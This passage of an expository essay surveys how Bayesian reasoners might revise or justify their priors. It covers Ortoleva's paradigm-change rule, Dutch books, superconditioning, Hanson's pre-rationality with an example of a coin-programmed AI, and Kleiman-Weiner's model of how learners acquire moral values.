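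For twenty alternating coin tosses and a uniform prior, let $T$ be the number of switches. The data have 19, the maximum, and a replica matches this about 1.4 times in a million. The model fails the check, even though the reasoner has not yet thought of alternation as a hypothesis. If $T$ were the number of heads, the model would pass, because it predicts about ten heads in twenty tosses. To choose the number of switches as $T$, someone has to suspect that the order of the tosses matters or notice the pattern in a plot.

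Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check models with plots. In a study of American state legislatures, Gelman and a colleague first assumed that redrawing the electoral districts shifted the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that this was wrong, and their new model led them to conclude instead that redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

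A statistician can check a learned prior in the same way. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, endorses a proposal by two other statisticians to test layered models by simulating new groups. In the marble example, the statistician would generate new bags from the fitted hyperparameters and compare them with the real ones.

The method does not determine how badly a model must fit before it is replaced, or which model should come next. Gelman and Shalizi accept this because they assume from the start that every model in social science is false, and they use the checks to find where each one fails. If they already have two rival models in mind, they usually prefer to build a larger model that contains both.

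### Switching priors after a surprise

The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a definite rule for when to abandon a prior and what to adopt instead. In Ortoleva (2010), *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, the reasoner has a prior over priors, $\rho$, and a threshold $\varepsilon$, which is at least 0 and below 1. They begin by adopting the single prior $\pi$ to which $\rho$ gives the most weight. When they learn that $A$ is true, they do one of two things:

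- If $\pi(A) > \varepsilon$, they keep $\pi$ and condition it on $A$.
- If $\pi(A) \le \varepsilon$, they return to $\rho$, multiply the weight of every prior by the probability that prior gave to $A$, and rescale. They then adopt the prior with the highest new weight and condition it on $A$.

The weights must always produce a unique winner. Otherwise, as Ortoleva points out, the rule would be compatible with any beliefs.

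In the coin example, $\rho$ puts 0.999 on "fair" and 0.001 on "alternates", the threshold is 0.001, and $A$ is the full record of tosses so far. After ten alternating tosses, the record has a probability of 1/1,024 under the fair coin, which fails the test. But the fair coin still has the highest weight, so the reasoner adopts it again. After the eleventh, the weights favor alternation by 1,024 to 999, and the reasoner's probability that the pattern will continue jumps from 0.5 to 1. A Bayesian who averaged over both priors would say 0.75. With a threshold of zero, the reasoner would never switch, because every finite record has some probability under a fair coin.

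Ortoleva derives the rule from axioms about choice. He replaces the usual requirement that later choices agree with earlier plans with an axiom that rules out circular reactions to news. Suppose that learning $A_1$ would make someone certain of $A_2$, learning $A_2$ would make them certain of $A_3$, and learning $A_3$ would make them certain of $A_1$. The axiom requires them to have the same preferences after learning any one of the three.

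He offers this mainly as a realistic description of people. An investor may rely on one economic model until a crash that was very improbable under that model, and only then consider others. He acknowledges that a standard Bayesian with a prior over priors would average the models. Picking one is the same shortcut as in empirical Bayes, usually excused on the grounds that working through many models takes a lot of effort. As advice, the rule has a more serious limitation. The replacement must already have some weight in $\rho$, so a reasoner who never thought of alternation could not switch to it.

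### Noticing a new possibility

Being unaware of an event differs from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives it zero probability would be willing to bet everything against it, while someone unaware of it would not bet either way. Economists have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for revising probabilities when a reasoner becomes aware of a new possibility. It requires the reasoner to keep the relative probabilities of everything they had already considered.

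Suppose a reasoner gives $p$ a probability of 2/3 and then, for the first time, thinks of a second question, $q$. They must divide their probability among four cases: $p$ with $q$, $p$ without $q$, $q$ without $p$, and neither. The values 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 satisfy the rule because they leave $p$ at 2/3, but so do infinitely many others. For the coin, the rule would preserve the relative odds of the different biases but would not determine how much probability to give alternation.

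Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why a reasoner should trust the old ratios at all, given that they had overlooked something. His alternative has four steps:

1. Form a second-order belief $\sigma$ over the possible priors.
2. Adopt the prior with the highest second-order probability.
3. On becoming aware of a new possibility, form a second-order belief $\bar\sigma$ over priors that include it. For any set of old priors, all the new priors that extend them must have the same total weight under $\bar\sigma$ as the old ones had under $\sigma$.
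4. Adopt the new prior with the highest weight under $\bar\sigma$.

The prior adopted in the fourth step need not extend the one adopted in the second. Suppose the reasoner puts 0.99 on a prior that gives $p$ a probability of 1/2, and 0.01 on one that gives it 2/3. After noticing $q$, they can think of a hundred ways to extend the first prior and only one way to extend the second. If the hundred share the 0.99 equally, each has 0.0099, which is less than 0.01. The reasoner's probability for $p$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although they were 99% confident in the old figure and have learned nothing about $p$. (The extension that Schipper prints for the second prior would make $p$ 3/4 probable, but the values 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 from earlier in the note repair the example.)

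Schipper presents this both as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalisation of it, suited to ideas or experiences that transform how someone sees the world. The criticism is more convincing. In the example, the first prior is replaced only because the reasoner could extend it in more ways, which is no reason to doubt it. Someone who averaged over the second-order belief would give $p$ a probability of 0.502 both before and after noticing $q$. The rule lets a new idea replace an old prior, but it does not ensure that the idea was relevant to the prior's merits.

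### Betting against a planned switch

The classic objection to all such rules is that a bettor can exploit a reasoner who follows them by using a diachronic Dutch book. This is a set of bets, made at different times, that the reasoner considers fair when each is offered but that together guarantee the reasoner a loss.

Consider the reasoner who follows Ortoleva's rule with the coin. Before the first toss they bet as if the coin were fair, so they give a probability of 1/1,024 to the first eleven tosses alternating. If that happens, they consider the twelfth toss equally likely to continue the pattern or break it. A bettor who knows the rule makes two deals with them:

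- The bettor buys a ticket for $512 that pays $1,024 if the twelfth toss continues the pattern. The deal is off unless the first eleven alternate.
- The bettor sells them a ticket for 50 cents that pays $512 if the first eleven alternate.

If the first eleven do not alternate, the bettor keeps the 50 cents. If they do, the reasoner switches priors, becomes certain that the pattern will continue, and is willing to buy the first ticket back for $1,024. The bettor makes $512 on that ticket, pays out $512 on the other, and again keeps the 50 cents.

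For a ticket that pays one dollar, the guaranteed profit is the probability of the surprise multiplied by the difference between the planned new probability and the conditional probability. Here that is half of 1/1,024, or about a twentieth of a cent, so rare switches cost little. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows more generally that a decision-maker who is almost always Bayesian is open only to small Dutch books.

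The argument applies to departures from Bayes' rule that the reasoner plans, or that a bettor can otherwise predict, after events on which both could have bet in advance. It does not rule out keeping a ranked list of priors to use after events of zero probability, because the guaranteed profit is then zero. It also does not cover an unplanned change of mind that the bettor could not predict, because the bettor would not know which tickets to buy.

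A reasoner also cannot arrange bets beforehand on a possibility they have not imagined. In Schipper's example, a bettor who had already thought of $q$ could buy a ticket on $p$ from the reasoner at 50 cents on the dollar, mention $q$, and sell the ticket back for 67 cents. The profit is certain, but it depends on an idea the reasoner lacked, so it does not show that the reasoner's plans were inconsistent. Ordinary reverse Bayesianism would have kept the price at 50 cents.

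Model checking is vulnerable only if the statistician bets at the model's odds and has decided in advance which results will make them switch models, and which model they will switch to. Gelman and Shalizi reject the first condition, because they use a prior to stabilise estimates and do not claim to believe it.

A consistent reasoner can also lose money. The reasoner who insists on independent tosses is immune to Dutch books, but will still sell a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the alternating coin continues its pattern, and will lose 50 cents on every toss while the pattern lasts. The Dutch book argument is a good reason to include foreseeable surprises in the joint distribution from the beginning, but it isn't a good reason to keep a distribution that has plainly failed.

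### Conditioning in a richer space

Someone may also seem to leave Bayes' rule when they have really learned something they could not put into words. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, examines when a shift in probabilities could be of this kind. Take a shift from $P$ to $P'$ over a set of possibilities $\omega$. It counts as superconditioning if someone could add further propositions, with a probability distribution $Q$ over the larger space, so that $Q$ agrees with $P$ about the original possibilities and conditioning $Q$ on one of the new propositions gives $P'$. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that this is possible exactly when, for some number $B$,

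$$P'(\omega)\le B\,P(\omega)\quad\text{for every }\omega.$$

If the number of possibilities is finite, any change in their probabilities can be represented as learning some proposition, provided that no probability rises from zero. Suppose a reasoner's probability for "alternates" goes from 0.001 to 0.9 before they have seen any tosses. One can represent this as learning a proposition that is 8,991 times as probable if the coin alternates as if it is fair. One can always add such a proposition to the mathematics, whether or not the reasoner had any evidence. But a reasoner whose model excluded alternation would have to raise its probability from zero, and that change cannot be represented this way.

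Huttegger proves a stricter result for someone who might end up with any of several posteriors, $P_1,\dots,P_n$. The whole set is representable exactly when the prior is a weighted average of them:

$$P(\omega)=\sum_i B_i\,P_i(\omega),\qquad B_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i B_i=1.$$

This is a general form of the reflection principle. The plan that the bettor exploited fails it. Before the first toss, the reasoner gives a probability of 1/2,048 to eleven alternating tosses followed by a break in the pattern. After eleven tosses, every posterior they could have gives that sequence a probability of zero, because either the pattern has already broken or they have switched and become certain that it will continue. Any average of these posterior probabilities is therefore zero, not 1/2,048. Yet the switch passes the first test if one looks only at the final belief.

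Huttegger regards superconditioning as, at best, necessary for rational learning. The added propositions may be mathematical fictions that correspond to no evidence. He describes a person who will end up in one of two states of belief, in each of which they are 90% sure they are in the other. A prior that averages the two states satisfies the theorem, although both states are clearly defective.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, reach a related result for people who do not fully trust what they are told. A standard Bayesian's posterior does not change if a signal becomes rarer by the same factor under every hypothesis. Noor and Yang drop this property and keep the other behavioural properties of Bayesian updating. The resulting agent is equivalent to a Bayesian who is uncertain how the signals arise, and appears to depart from Bayes' rule because the observer's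 model leaves out that uncertainty.

### New theories from the upper layers

Layered models can reach unlisted hypotheses without leaving Bayes' rule. Philosophers of science call the difficulty of handling such hypotheses the problem of new theories. The usual Bayesian response has been to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis and transfer part of it to each new theory as it appears. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, object that there is no principled way to decide how much to reserve or transfer. They propose an upper layer that contains instructions for building theories and the probability of each step. Every theory the instructions can produce then has a prior probability, even if nobody has written it down.

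Their example concerns the causes of illness. The upper layer specifies that there are behaviours, diseases and symptoms, and that causes run only from behaviours to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. It also gives a probability for each possible link and assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers of diseases. Suppose factory work is found to be correlated with chest pain. A direct link would break the rules, and a path through any known disease might imply other correlations that do not occur. The best remaining theory contains a disease that nobody had considered. The upper layer gave this theory a very low initial probability, but ordinary conditioning can raise it above its rivals.

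The same approach works for the coin. Suppose the prior gives 0.001 to "the tosses repeat a fixed pattern" and the rest to a fair coin. Patterns of length $k$ get a fraction $2^{-k}$ of that 0.001, divided equally among the $2^k$ possible patterns. Repeating heads-heads-tails then has a prior of 1 in 64,000, even if the reasoner has never specifically thought of it. After twenty tosses that follow this pattern, the odds favor it over a fair coin by about 16 to 1. The reasoner avoids the problem with retrospective priors because the pattern's weight comes from a general rule chosen before the tosses.

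A reasoner can search a space of theories without listing them all. Henderson and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that makes a random change to the current theory, compares the prior and likelihood of the two versions, and then keeps or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the comparison. Over many steps, the theories it visits approximate the posterior. They also report a test with a simpler scheme of diseases and symptoms, with 16 variables. After 20 examples, the layered learner favoured the correct general scheme but could not yet identify any particular link. With a few more examples it identified the links almost perfectly, while a learner without the upper layer also gave substantial probability to links that did not exist.

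This greatly extends what conditioning can do, but the hierarchy itself has to stay fixed. The coin reasoner with repeating patterns would never learn that heads come up only on the prime-numbered tosses, because no repeating pattern produces that sequence. Henderson and colleagues adopt the philosopher John Earman's distinction between weak revolutions, in which the new theory was already possible within the existing space though nobody had formulated it, and strong revolutions, in which it was not. They claim to account only for weak revolutions, and they doubt that pure strong ones are common, since historical examples usually turn out to draw heavily on earlier frameworks. If a strong revolution does occur, the scientist still has to write a new joint distribution.

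## Whether the origin of a prior is evidence about it

Learning where a prior came from may also be a reason to revise it. The reasons given so far mostly concern how the prior handles data, such as draws from other bags or a run of tosses that the model cannot explain. Suppose someone is convinced that fleas sing, then discovers that an experimenter adjusted their brain to give them odd beliefs. They have learned nothing new about fleas, but keeping the conviction seems irrational. The economist Robin Hanson uses this case in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) to ask what follows for people whose priors came from their genes and upbringing.

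### Pre-rationality

The standard Bayesian model of several agents cannot represent this question, because it gives each agent one prior that is the same in every possible state of the world. No agent can therefore be uncertain about anyone's prior. An agent cannot think, for example, "I had an equal chance of inheriting my mother's optimism or my father's pessimism, and so did my sister."

Hanson therefore embeds the model in a larger one, where each state pairs an ordinary state of the world with an assignment $(p_1,\dots,p_N)$ of priors to the $N$ agents. Agent $i$'s pre-prior, $q_i$, is a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what the agent considers reasonable to believe from a standpoint before anyone has a prior. The weights in a meta-prior concern which prior fits the coin or the bags, while a pre-prior also covers which prior each agent gets and whether that is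 connected to the facts.

An agent is pre-rational if, for every ordinary event $E$,

$$q_i(E \mid p_1,\dots,p_N) = p_i(E).$$

Under this equation, the agent's prior equals the pre-prior conditioned on which agent received which prior. The equation must hold for assignments that could have occurred as well as for the actual one. It resembles the reflection principle from Samet's work, extended to priors that the agent never had.

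People know about genes only from experience, which an agent without a prior could not have had. Hanson deals with this by adding the same background information $B$ to both sides:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1,\dots,p_N, B) = p_i(E \mid B).$$

### Why different priors require a dispute about origins

Only agent $i$'s own prior appears on the right of the equation, so once that prior is fixed, other people's priors do not affect the probability of $E$. A pre-rational agent must therefore believe that their own prior would have been different only if the events it forecasts had been more or less likely. They must also believe that other people's priors carry no information about those events beyond what their own prior provides.

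Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. Call them Ann and Bob, and suppose that Ann's prior makes a finite universe 0.8 probable on these data and Bob's makes it 0.3 probable. The condition fixes what each must believe about a world in which nature had swapped their priors:

| Probability of a finite universe | Actual assignment | Priors swapped |
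|---|---|---|
| Under Ann's pre-prior | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Under Bob's pre-prior | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Ann must think that the size of the universe had a bearing on who got which prior, because otherwise the two numbers in her row would be equal, and so would the two priors. Suppose both astronomers give each assignment an even chance before considering the size of the universe. By Bayes' rule, Ann must then believe that, in a finite universe, she had a 73% chance of getting the prior that favours a finite universe, while Bob must put that chance at 27%. This disagreement is the origin dispute in Hanson's title. It could not arise if they shared a single pre-prior $q$, because both priors would then equal $q(E \mid p_1, p_2)$.

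Genetics supports neither astronomer, because Mendel's rules of inheritance apply equally to both and the shuffling of their parents' genes did not depend on the size of the universe. Hanson thinks the same of culture, since standard theories give little reason to think that some children are better than others at copying the more accurate attitudes around them. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post written twelve years after the paper, Hanson summarises what each astronomer has to believe as "my prior had special origins". An astronomer can easily avoid this belief by having the same prior as everyone else.

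Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. People who go on disagreeing often explain this by saying they have different priors, and Hanson wanted to rule out that explanation.

However, the condition only requires consistency. Ann could satisfy it by keeping her prior and deciding that its origin made it more reliable than most. The case against her doing so depends on what we know about genes and upbringing, and it would fail for anyone with good evidence that their prior came from an unusually reliable source.

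### An optimist made by a coin toss

Hanson's paper has no numerical example, so Wei Dai worked one out on LessWrong in 2009. A programmer is building an AI with a prior about coin A, which will be tossed later. The programmer chooses the prior by tossing coin B. One result gives the AI an optimistic prior, with a 0.6 chance that A lands heads, and the other gives it a pessimistic prior, with a 0.4 chance. The AI gets the optimistic prior and then learns how the programmer chose it. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* has a cruder version, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's optimism by mashing the number pad.

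The programmer assures the AI that the coins are independent. If the AI accepts this and still gives heads a probability of 0.6, its pre-prior is the one in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the pre-prior that pre-rationality would require.

| Prior installed, result of coin A | Independent coins | Pre-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, heads | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Optimistic, tails | 0.20 | 0.20 |
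| Pessimistic, heads | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pessimistic, tails | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The columns differ only in the lower two rows, which describe an AI that was never built. In the middle column, heads has a probability of 0.6 whichever prior the programmer installs, but the condition requires 0.4 for the pessimistic AI. No other value would satisfy the condition, because independence requires the probability of heads to be the same under both priors and the condition requires it to differ. The right-hand column satisfies the condition only by making coin B a predictor of coin A.

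When Wei Dai asked what the AI should do, Hanson suggested that it replace its prior with whatever the pre-prior implies. Wei Dai pointed out that this changes nothing. If the AI conditions the middle column on having received the optimistic prior, it gets 0.6 again.

One commenter doubted that failing the condition is always a fault. Suppose a lottery determines who will build an AI. A sensible person wins and builds one that gives any three-digit lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If a superstitious person had won instead, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. To be pre-rational, the sensible AI would have to believe that in that case her ticket would have been a hundred times more likely to win. It seems far more reasonable for it to think the other AI would have been wrong. Hanson accepted that an agent who thinks "if a crazy person had programmed me, I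 would have crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition, but said his real target was disagreement among people who all accept that none of them is crazy.

This limitation is serious because failing the condition shows that an agent does not trust every prior it might have had, but its actual prior may be the good one. The argument is most convincing when nothing about the process favours one prior over the other, as with the two AIs whose priors were set by a coin toss.

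### What the condition leaves out

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski (2018) agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with the coin-made optimist, even though the optimist breaks no law of probability. But he finds it hard to state the fault as a rule the optimist could follow.

An agent normally knows its own prior and assigns zero probability to having a different one, so conditioning on "the programmer gave me the pessimistic prior" would mean dividing by zero. Hanson avoids this by assigning the pre-prior to an imaginary earlier agent. It is then unclear where the pre-prior comes from and why the actual agent should care about it, since the actual agent doesn't believe it or use it to make decisions. Demski considers treating the pre-prior as the agent's own view of how things would have been if its prior had been different. He finds this less objectionable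 but doubts it will work, because it depends on unsettled questions about counterfactual reasoning. He would prefer a version of the condition that uses only the agent's own prior.

Demski also discusses Wei Dai's complaint that the paper doesn't explain how an agent could become pre-rational. Hanson replied in the comments that rationality is too hard a problem for anyone to produce a complete algorithm at once, and that he was contributing one constraint. Demski answered that Wei Dai had asked a much narrower question, about an agent that is already an ideal Bayesian in the usual sense. He compared pre-rationality to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. John Nash could reasonably propose the idea without explaining how players would reach an equilibrium. Later work found that players often cannot easily reach one, which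 suggests that the assumptions behind the idea are too demanding. Demski thinks that a lasting failure to explain how agents become pre-rational would likewise count against pre-rationality.

He does give one case where repair seems possible. Cosmic rays occasionally overwrite some of the probabilities stored in a robot's memory. Its designers can build it to restore them when it finds evidence of a hit, as long as the damage is not too great.

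The two cases look less alike if we treat the installed probability as an instrument reading. Coin B has a one-half chance of installing 0.6 whether coin A lands heads or tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reading is no evidence about A. A probability written by a cosmic ray is equally uninformative. The origin of a prior is therefore evidence about how far to rely on it, but an agent that stops relying on it needs another probability. The robot can rebuild one from undamaged memory. The optimist has no other opinion about coin A, so it would need a further prior, perhaps one that treats heads and tails alike, and could then ask where that prior came from.

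Wei Dai suggested using the symmetry between the two possible AIs. Each could infer that if it moved to 0.5, its counterpart would do the same, and no other number has this property. This is a good solution for two mirror-image priors, but the priors that genes and upbringing might have produced are unlikely to be symmetric.

Wei Dai also thought the argument proves too much. If people should discount beliefs that came from an arbitrary shuffle of genes, perhaps they should discount their values too, and everyone should want the same things. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they should not differ just because the believers do, whereas values are about the person who has them. Demski agrees that averaging values seems much less reasonable than averaging beliefs, but considers the line between the two somewhat fuzzy.

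### Moving towards the average of the species

Demski reads Hanson as advising people to shift their optimism or pessimism towards the human average once they learn that their own level is a genetic accident. Hanson is more cautious in the paper, where he allows that a prior based on the average attitudes of the species may not violate pre-rationality, but adds that this would not justify differences within the species. There is some reason to treat the average differently. Hanson mentions that humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment, and in that case the average would depend on how harsh the environment was, unlike the differences between siblings.

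A commenter called zulupineapple saw no reason to prefer the average prior if nothing had pushed the species towards the truth. In their example, everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and sets their prior to the result divided by ten. The average prior is 0.35, but they doubted that moving from one arbitrary number to another would improve anyone's accuracy.

Demski replied that averaging removes random variation without adding bias, and so reduces the expected squared error. In the die example, the expected squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.42 for a true proposition and from 0.15 to 0.12 for a false one. Demski is right, but the gain is small, and the bias towards calling propositions false remains. If half the propositions are true, a prior of 0.5 for all of them would do better.

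The calculation also assumes that the die has not yet been rolled or that its result is unknown. A person who rolled a six and believes the proposition to degree 0.6 will calculate, using their own prior, an expected squared error of 0.24 for staying at 0.6 and 0.30 for moving to 0.35. They will see a benefit in moving only if they already regard their 0.6 as a random roll rather than a fair estimate, and Hanson's condition was supposed to make them regard it that way.

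Another commenter, Dacyn, defended the average on different grounds, arguing that if people have any reason to trust their untested beliefs, it is largely that evolution favoured minds that get things right. That reason applies to the whole species, so moving to the average reduces noise while keeping the source of reliability. Zulupineapple replied that averaging over other groups, such as educated adults, would work even better. Demski thought averaging was better than doing nothing but worse than a proper Bayesian update, which treats other people's opinions as evidence and can even move someone away from the average.

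In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that a shared human inheritance could determine a common prior. A prior that covers everything must give some probability to having the experiences of a five-legged extraterrestrial. A human and an extraterrestrial have no reason to think differently before they know which creature they will be, so they should share a prior too. The same applies to beings governed by other laws of physics. Aaronson also considers a mathematical prior that favours experiences a short computer program could generate, but its results depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

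Aaronson concludes that people can have different priors because they are different people. Shakespeare's Julius Caesar thinks he is in no particular danger on the Ides of March, and he would not have been Caesar if he had thought otherwise. Aaronson adds that calculating what one would expect under another person's prior is very different from adopting that prior. If he is right, "Ann with Bob's prior" describes nobody, and Hanson's swap makes no sense. That is plausible for convictions central to someone's character but much less so for a belief that an experimenter implanted a few minutes ago, and Hanson's argument needs only some priors to be like the implanted belief. Aaronson also doesn't think that every prior is rational for the person who has it, so he still needs a way to rule out the irrational ones.

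### Priors that would lead to truth in many circumstances

In *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* (2008), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposes judging priors by whether they lead to true beliefs, whatever their origin, because belief aims at truth. But a prior that gave probability 1 to every truth would show knowledge rather than rationality. Someone with access to Wikipedia knows more than an ancient Greek without being much more rational. Schwarz therefore suggests that rational priors are robustly truth-conducive, meaning they would lead to true beliefs in many possible circumstances as well as the actual ones.

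Hanson asks whether the agent's prior would have been different if the facts had been, while Schwarz keeps the prior fixed and asks how well it would do if the facts were different. By Schwarz's standard, a prior chosen by a coin toss could therefore be good.

The difficulty is saying which circumstances count. Schwarz first tries possibilities close to the actual world, but this proposal gives the wrong result in three cases. Space and time are non-Euclidean, meaning that they do not obey the geometry taught in school, and our laws of nature rule out worlds where they do. The proposal would therefore allow people to be confident that space and time are non-Euclidean without any evidence. The laws do permit a brain in a vat with false experiences, yet it is rational to give that possibility little weight. Finally, if the moon landings turned out to have been a hoax, conspiracy theorists would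 have been right by luck, and it would still have been irrational to agree with them on the evidence we have.

Schwarz ends up counting possibilities by how probable they are before any evidence. A short calculation shows where this leads. Suppose a claim is true in a share $m$ of the circumstances, weighted by their importance. A prior that gives the claim probability $x$ has an average squared error of

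$$m(1-x)^2 + (1-m)x^2,$$

which is lowest when $x = m$. The best prior by this standard simply reproduces the weights. If heads and tails get equal weight, the ideal prior for coin A is 0.5, but an optimist who gives heads a weight of 0.6 will find that its own prior is ideal.

Schwarz accepts the consequence that a prior is robustly truth-conducive to the extent that it matches our own. This stops the regress, because he does not look for a further prior to justify the weights, but it makes the justification circular. He argues that if we had started out confident that space was non-Euclidean, we would have been irrational, because it could easily have turned out to be Euclidean. A commenter observed that "could easily have turned out" here means only that we now give it a high prior probability. Schwarz agreed, and compared his position to a view in ethics on which torturing kittens is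 wrong because we value not torturing them, and would still be wrong if we had valued the opposite. He called the position peculiar in both fields and said he would like a better one but did not know how to find it.

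## Learning what is good and bad with a layered model

Children rarely hear moral principles spelled out with their exceptions and priorities. Mostly they watch people make particular choices, and from these they learn how to treat people they have never met. Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped to build the marble model, later used the same layered approach to study this kind of learning. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes how a learner could infer what the people around her value and then form her own values.

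They cover only one part of morality, how much weight to give different people's interests. Societies disagree about this. For example, some treat hiring a relative as corruption, and others as a duty. They use "moral theory" to mean a set of weighted principles for valuing other people.

### Putting a number on concern for others

Let $R_i(s)$ be the welfare that person $i$ gets from an outcome $s$. A purely selfish person tries to maximise $R_i(s)$. Someone who also cares about others has the utility

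$$U_i(s) = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i(s) + \gamma_i\sum_{j\neq i} v_{ij}\,R_j(s),$$

where $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, is their general concern for others and $v_{ij}$ is the weight they put on person $j$. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a recursive utility calculus, because one person's utility contains other people's. Repeating the step gives a person who also cares about the people that $j$ cares about.

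A learner could not store a separate $v_{ij}$ for everyone she might meet. In the model, the weights come mainly from relationships:

$$v_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p\,f^p(i,j).$$

The function $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if relationship $p$ holds between people $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^p$ is the weight that person $i$ puts on that relationship. The relationships are kinship, belonging to the same group, a history of mutual help, belonging to a wider cooperative community, and being a person. A separate weight that person $i$ puts on themselves determines $\gamma_i$. The term $\phi_{ij}$ is an attachment, a feeling about one particular person that the principles do not explain.

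People in the model usually choose the option with the higher expected utility, but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an act is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,EU)$, where $EU$ is its expected utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a woman with $\gamma = 0.5$ can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 20. Helping changes her utility by $10v - 5$, so it is worthwhile if $v$ is above 0.5. With $\beta = 5$, the value in the simulations, she helps with probability 0.993 if $v$ is 0.6 and only 0.007 if $v$ is 0.4. Seeing her choice once therefore shifts an observer's odds between these two values by a factor of nearly 150.

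### Inferring what other people value

The learner treats people much as the earlier model treated bags of marbles. Acts are the data, each person's weights are the parameters, and the norms of the person's group are the hyperparameters:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g).$$

The vector $w^g$ is the group's average weighting of the principles, which the learner has to infer along with each member's weights. $\Sigma^g$ is the variation within the group, which the simulations hold fixed. The learner can see who is kin and who belongs to which group, but has to infer from behaviour who has a history of mutual help. Her prior is supposed to treat such ties as rare, but the printed formula lacks the minus sign needed for this.

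Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups of ten. A learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by her family and her own group. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the same model, reports that 223 of the first 500 choices came from two family members and only 65 from the ten people in the other group. The learner soon had good estimates for her own group but remained very unsure about the other one.

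She then forms her own values using a single best estimate of each person's weights. This plug-in method, discussed earlier, discards her uncertainty even about outsiders, about whom she has the least evidence.

### Meta-values and one learner

None of this inference determines the learner's own weights. For that, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add meta-values, which are preferences about what moral theory to hold. One of these, external alignment, moves the learner towards the values of the people she values. If $\hat w_L$ are her current weights, she chooses new weights $w_L$ to maximise

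$$-\sum_i v_{Li}(\hat w_L)\sum_p (w_L^p - w_i^p)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that each new weight is an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how much she values them:

$$w_L^p = \frac{\sum_i v_{Li}(\hat w_L)\,w_i^p}{\sum_i v_{Li}(\hat w_L)}.$$

Suppose a girl knows only her mother, a neighbour from the same group, and an outsider. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that people weigh only two principles, favouring their own group and caring about all people, and that the weights sum to one. The girl has correctly inferred that her mother puts 0.8 on the group and 0.2 on all people. The outsider has the same weights as the mother but belongs to a different group, and the neighbour puts 0.5 on each principle.

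At first the girl cares only about her mother, with an attachment of 1, so she copies her mother's weights. Those weights lead her to value the neighbour too and, to a small extent, the outsider. Their values then enter the average, which changes whom she values, and the process repeats until her weight on all people settles at 0.29. With an attachment of 10 to her mother it would settle at 0.22, close to her mother's own figure, and with an attachment of 0.1 it would settle at 0.32. Kleiman-Weiner used the same three strengths in a simulation with 20 caregivers and 20 learners and found a similar pattern. Strongly attached learners took on their caregiver's values, while weakly attached ones ended up near the average of their group.

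Averaging cannot produce values more impartial than any already present in the society. The other meta-value, internal alignment, can. It adjusts the learner's principles to fit her feelings about particular people, by maximising

$$-\sum_i\Big[v_{Li}(\hat w_L) - \sum_p w_L^p\,f^p(L,i)\Big]^2.$$

The bracket is the difference between how much she actually values person $i$, attachment included, and how much her new theory tells her to.

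Suppose the girl becomes fond of the outsider, with an attachment of 1. External alignment alone would lower her weight on all people from 0.29 to 0.27, because she would start to copy someone who strongly favours their own group. Internal alignment would raise that weight, because her theory gives the outsider much less weight than her feelings do, and she can narrow the gap only by caring more about people in general. If both meta-values count equally, her weight on all people settles at 0.38.

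Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe this as the difference between loving a saint, whose values one can copy, and loving a sinner. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the racial attitudes he grew up with. In the equation as written, the conflict never fully goes away, because the attachment is added to whatever the theory recommends. The gap reopens after each revision, and in the girl's case only the influence of other people's values stops her weights from moving further.

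People can become consistent in other ways. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay. He might come to value gay people more, but he might also love his child less or decide that his child is an exception. The model only lets the principles change. Hatred can also narrow those principles. In one simulation, a learner with impartial values shifted weight from all people to her own group after she came to hate a cooperative outsider.

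### Moral change over simulated generations

To study longer-term change, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had each generation of learners learn from the one before. They began with a society that cared mainly about kin and group, then introduced a moral exemplar with impartial values who influenced either 25% or 75% of the learners. Values shifted within one generation, and more so when the exemplar reached more people. The change persisted for a while, but it kept growing only when later generations also remembered the exemplar.

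Other simulations had no exemplar, but some learners in each generation formed an attachment to one person besides their caregiver. When learners chose this person at random, values barely changed if 5% of them formed such an attachment. At 15% the society eventually became impartial, and at 25% this took only three generations. But when the chance of choosing someone was proportional to how often the learner met them, most attachments stayed within the group, and even at 25% the impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others. Without internal alignment, the society hardly changed in any of these conditions.

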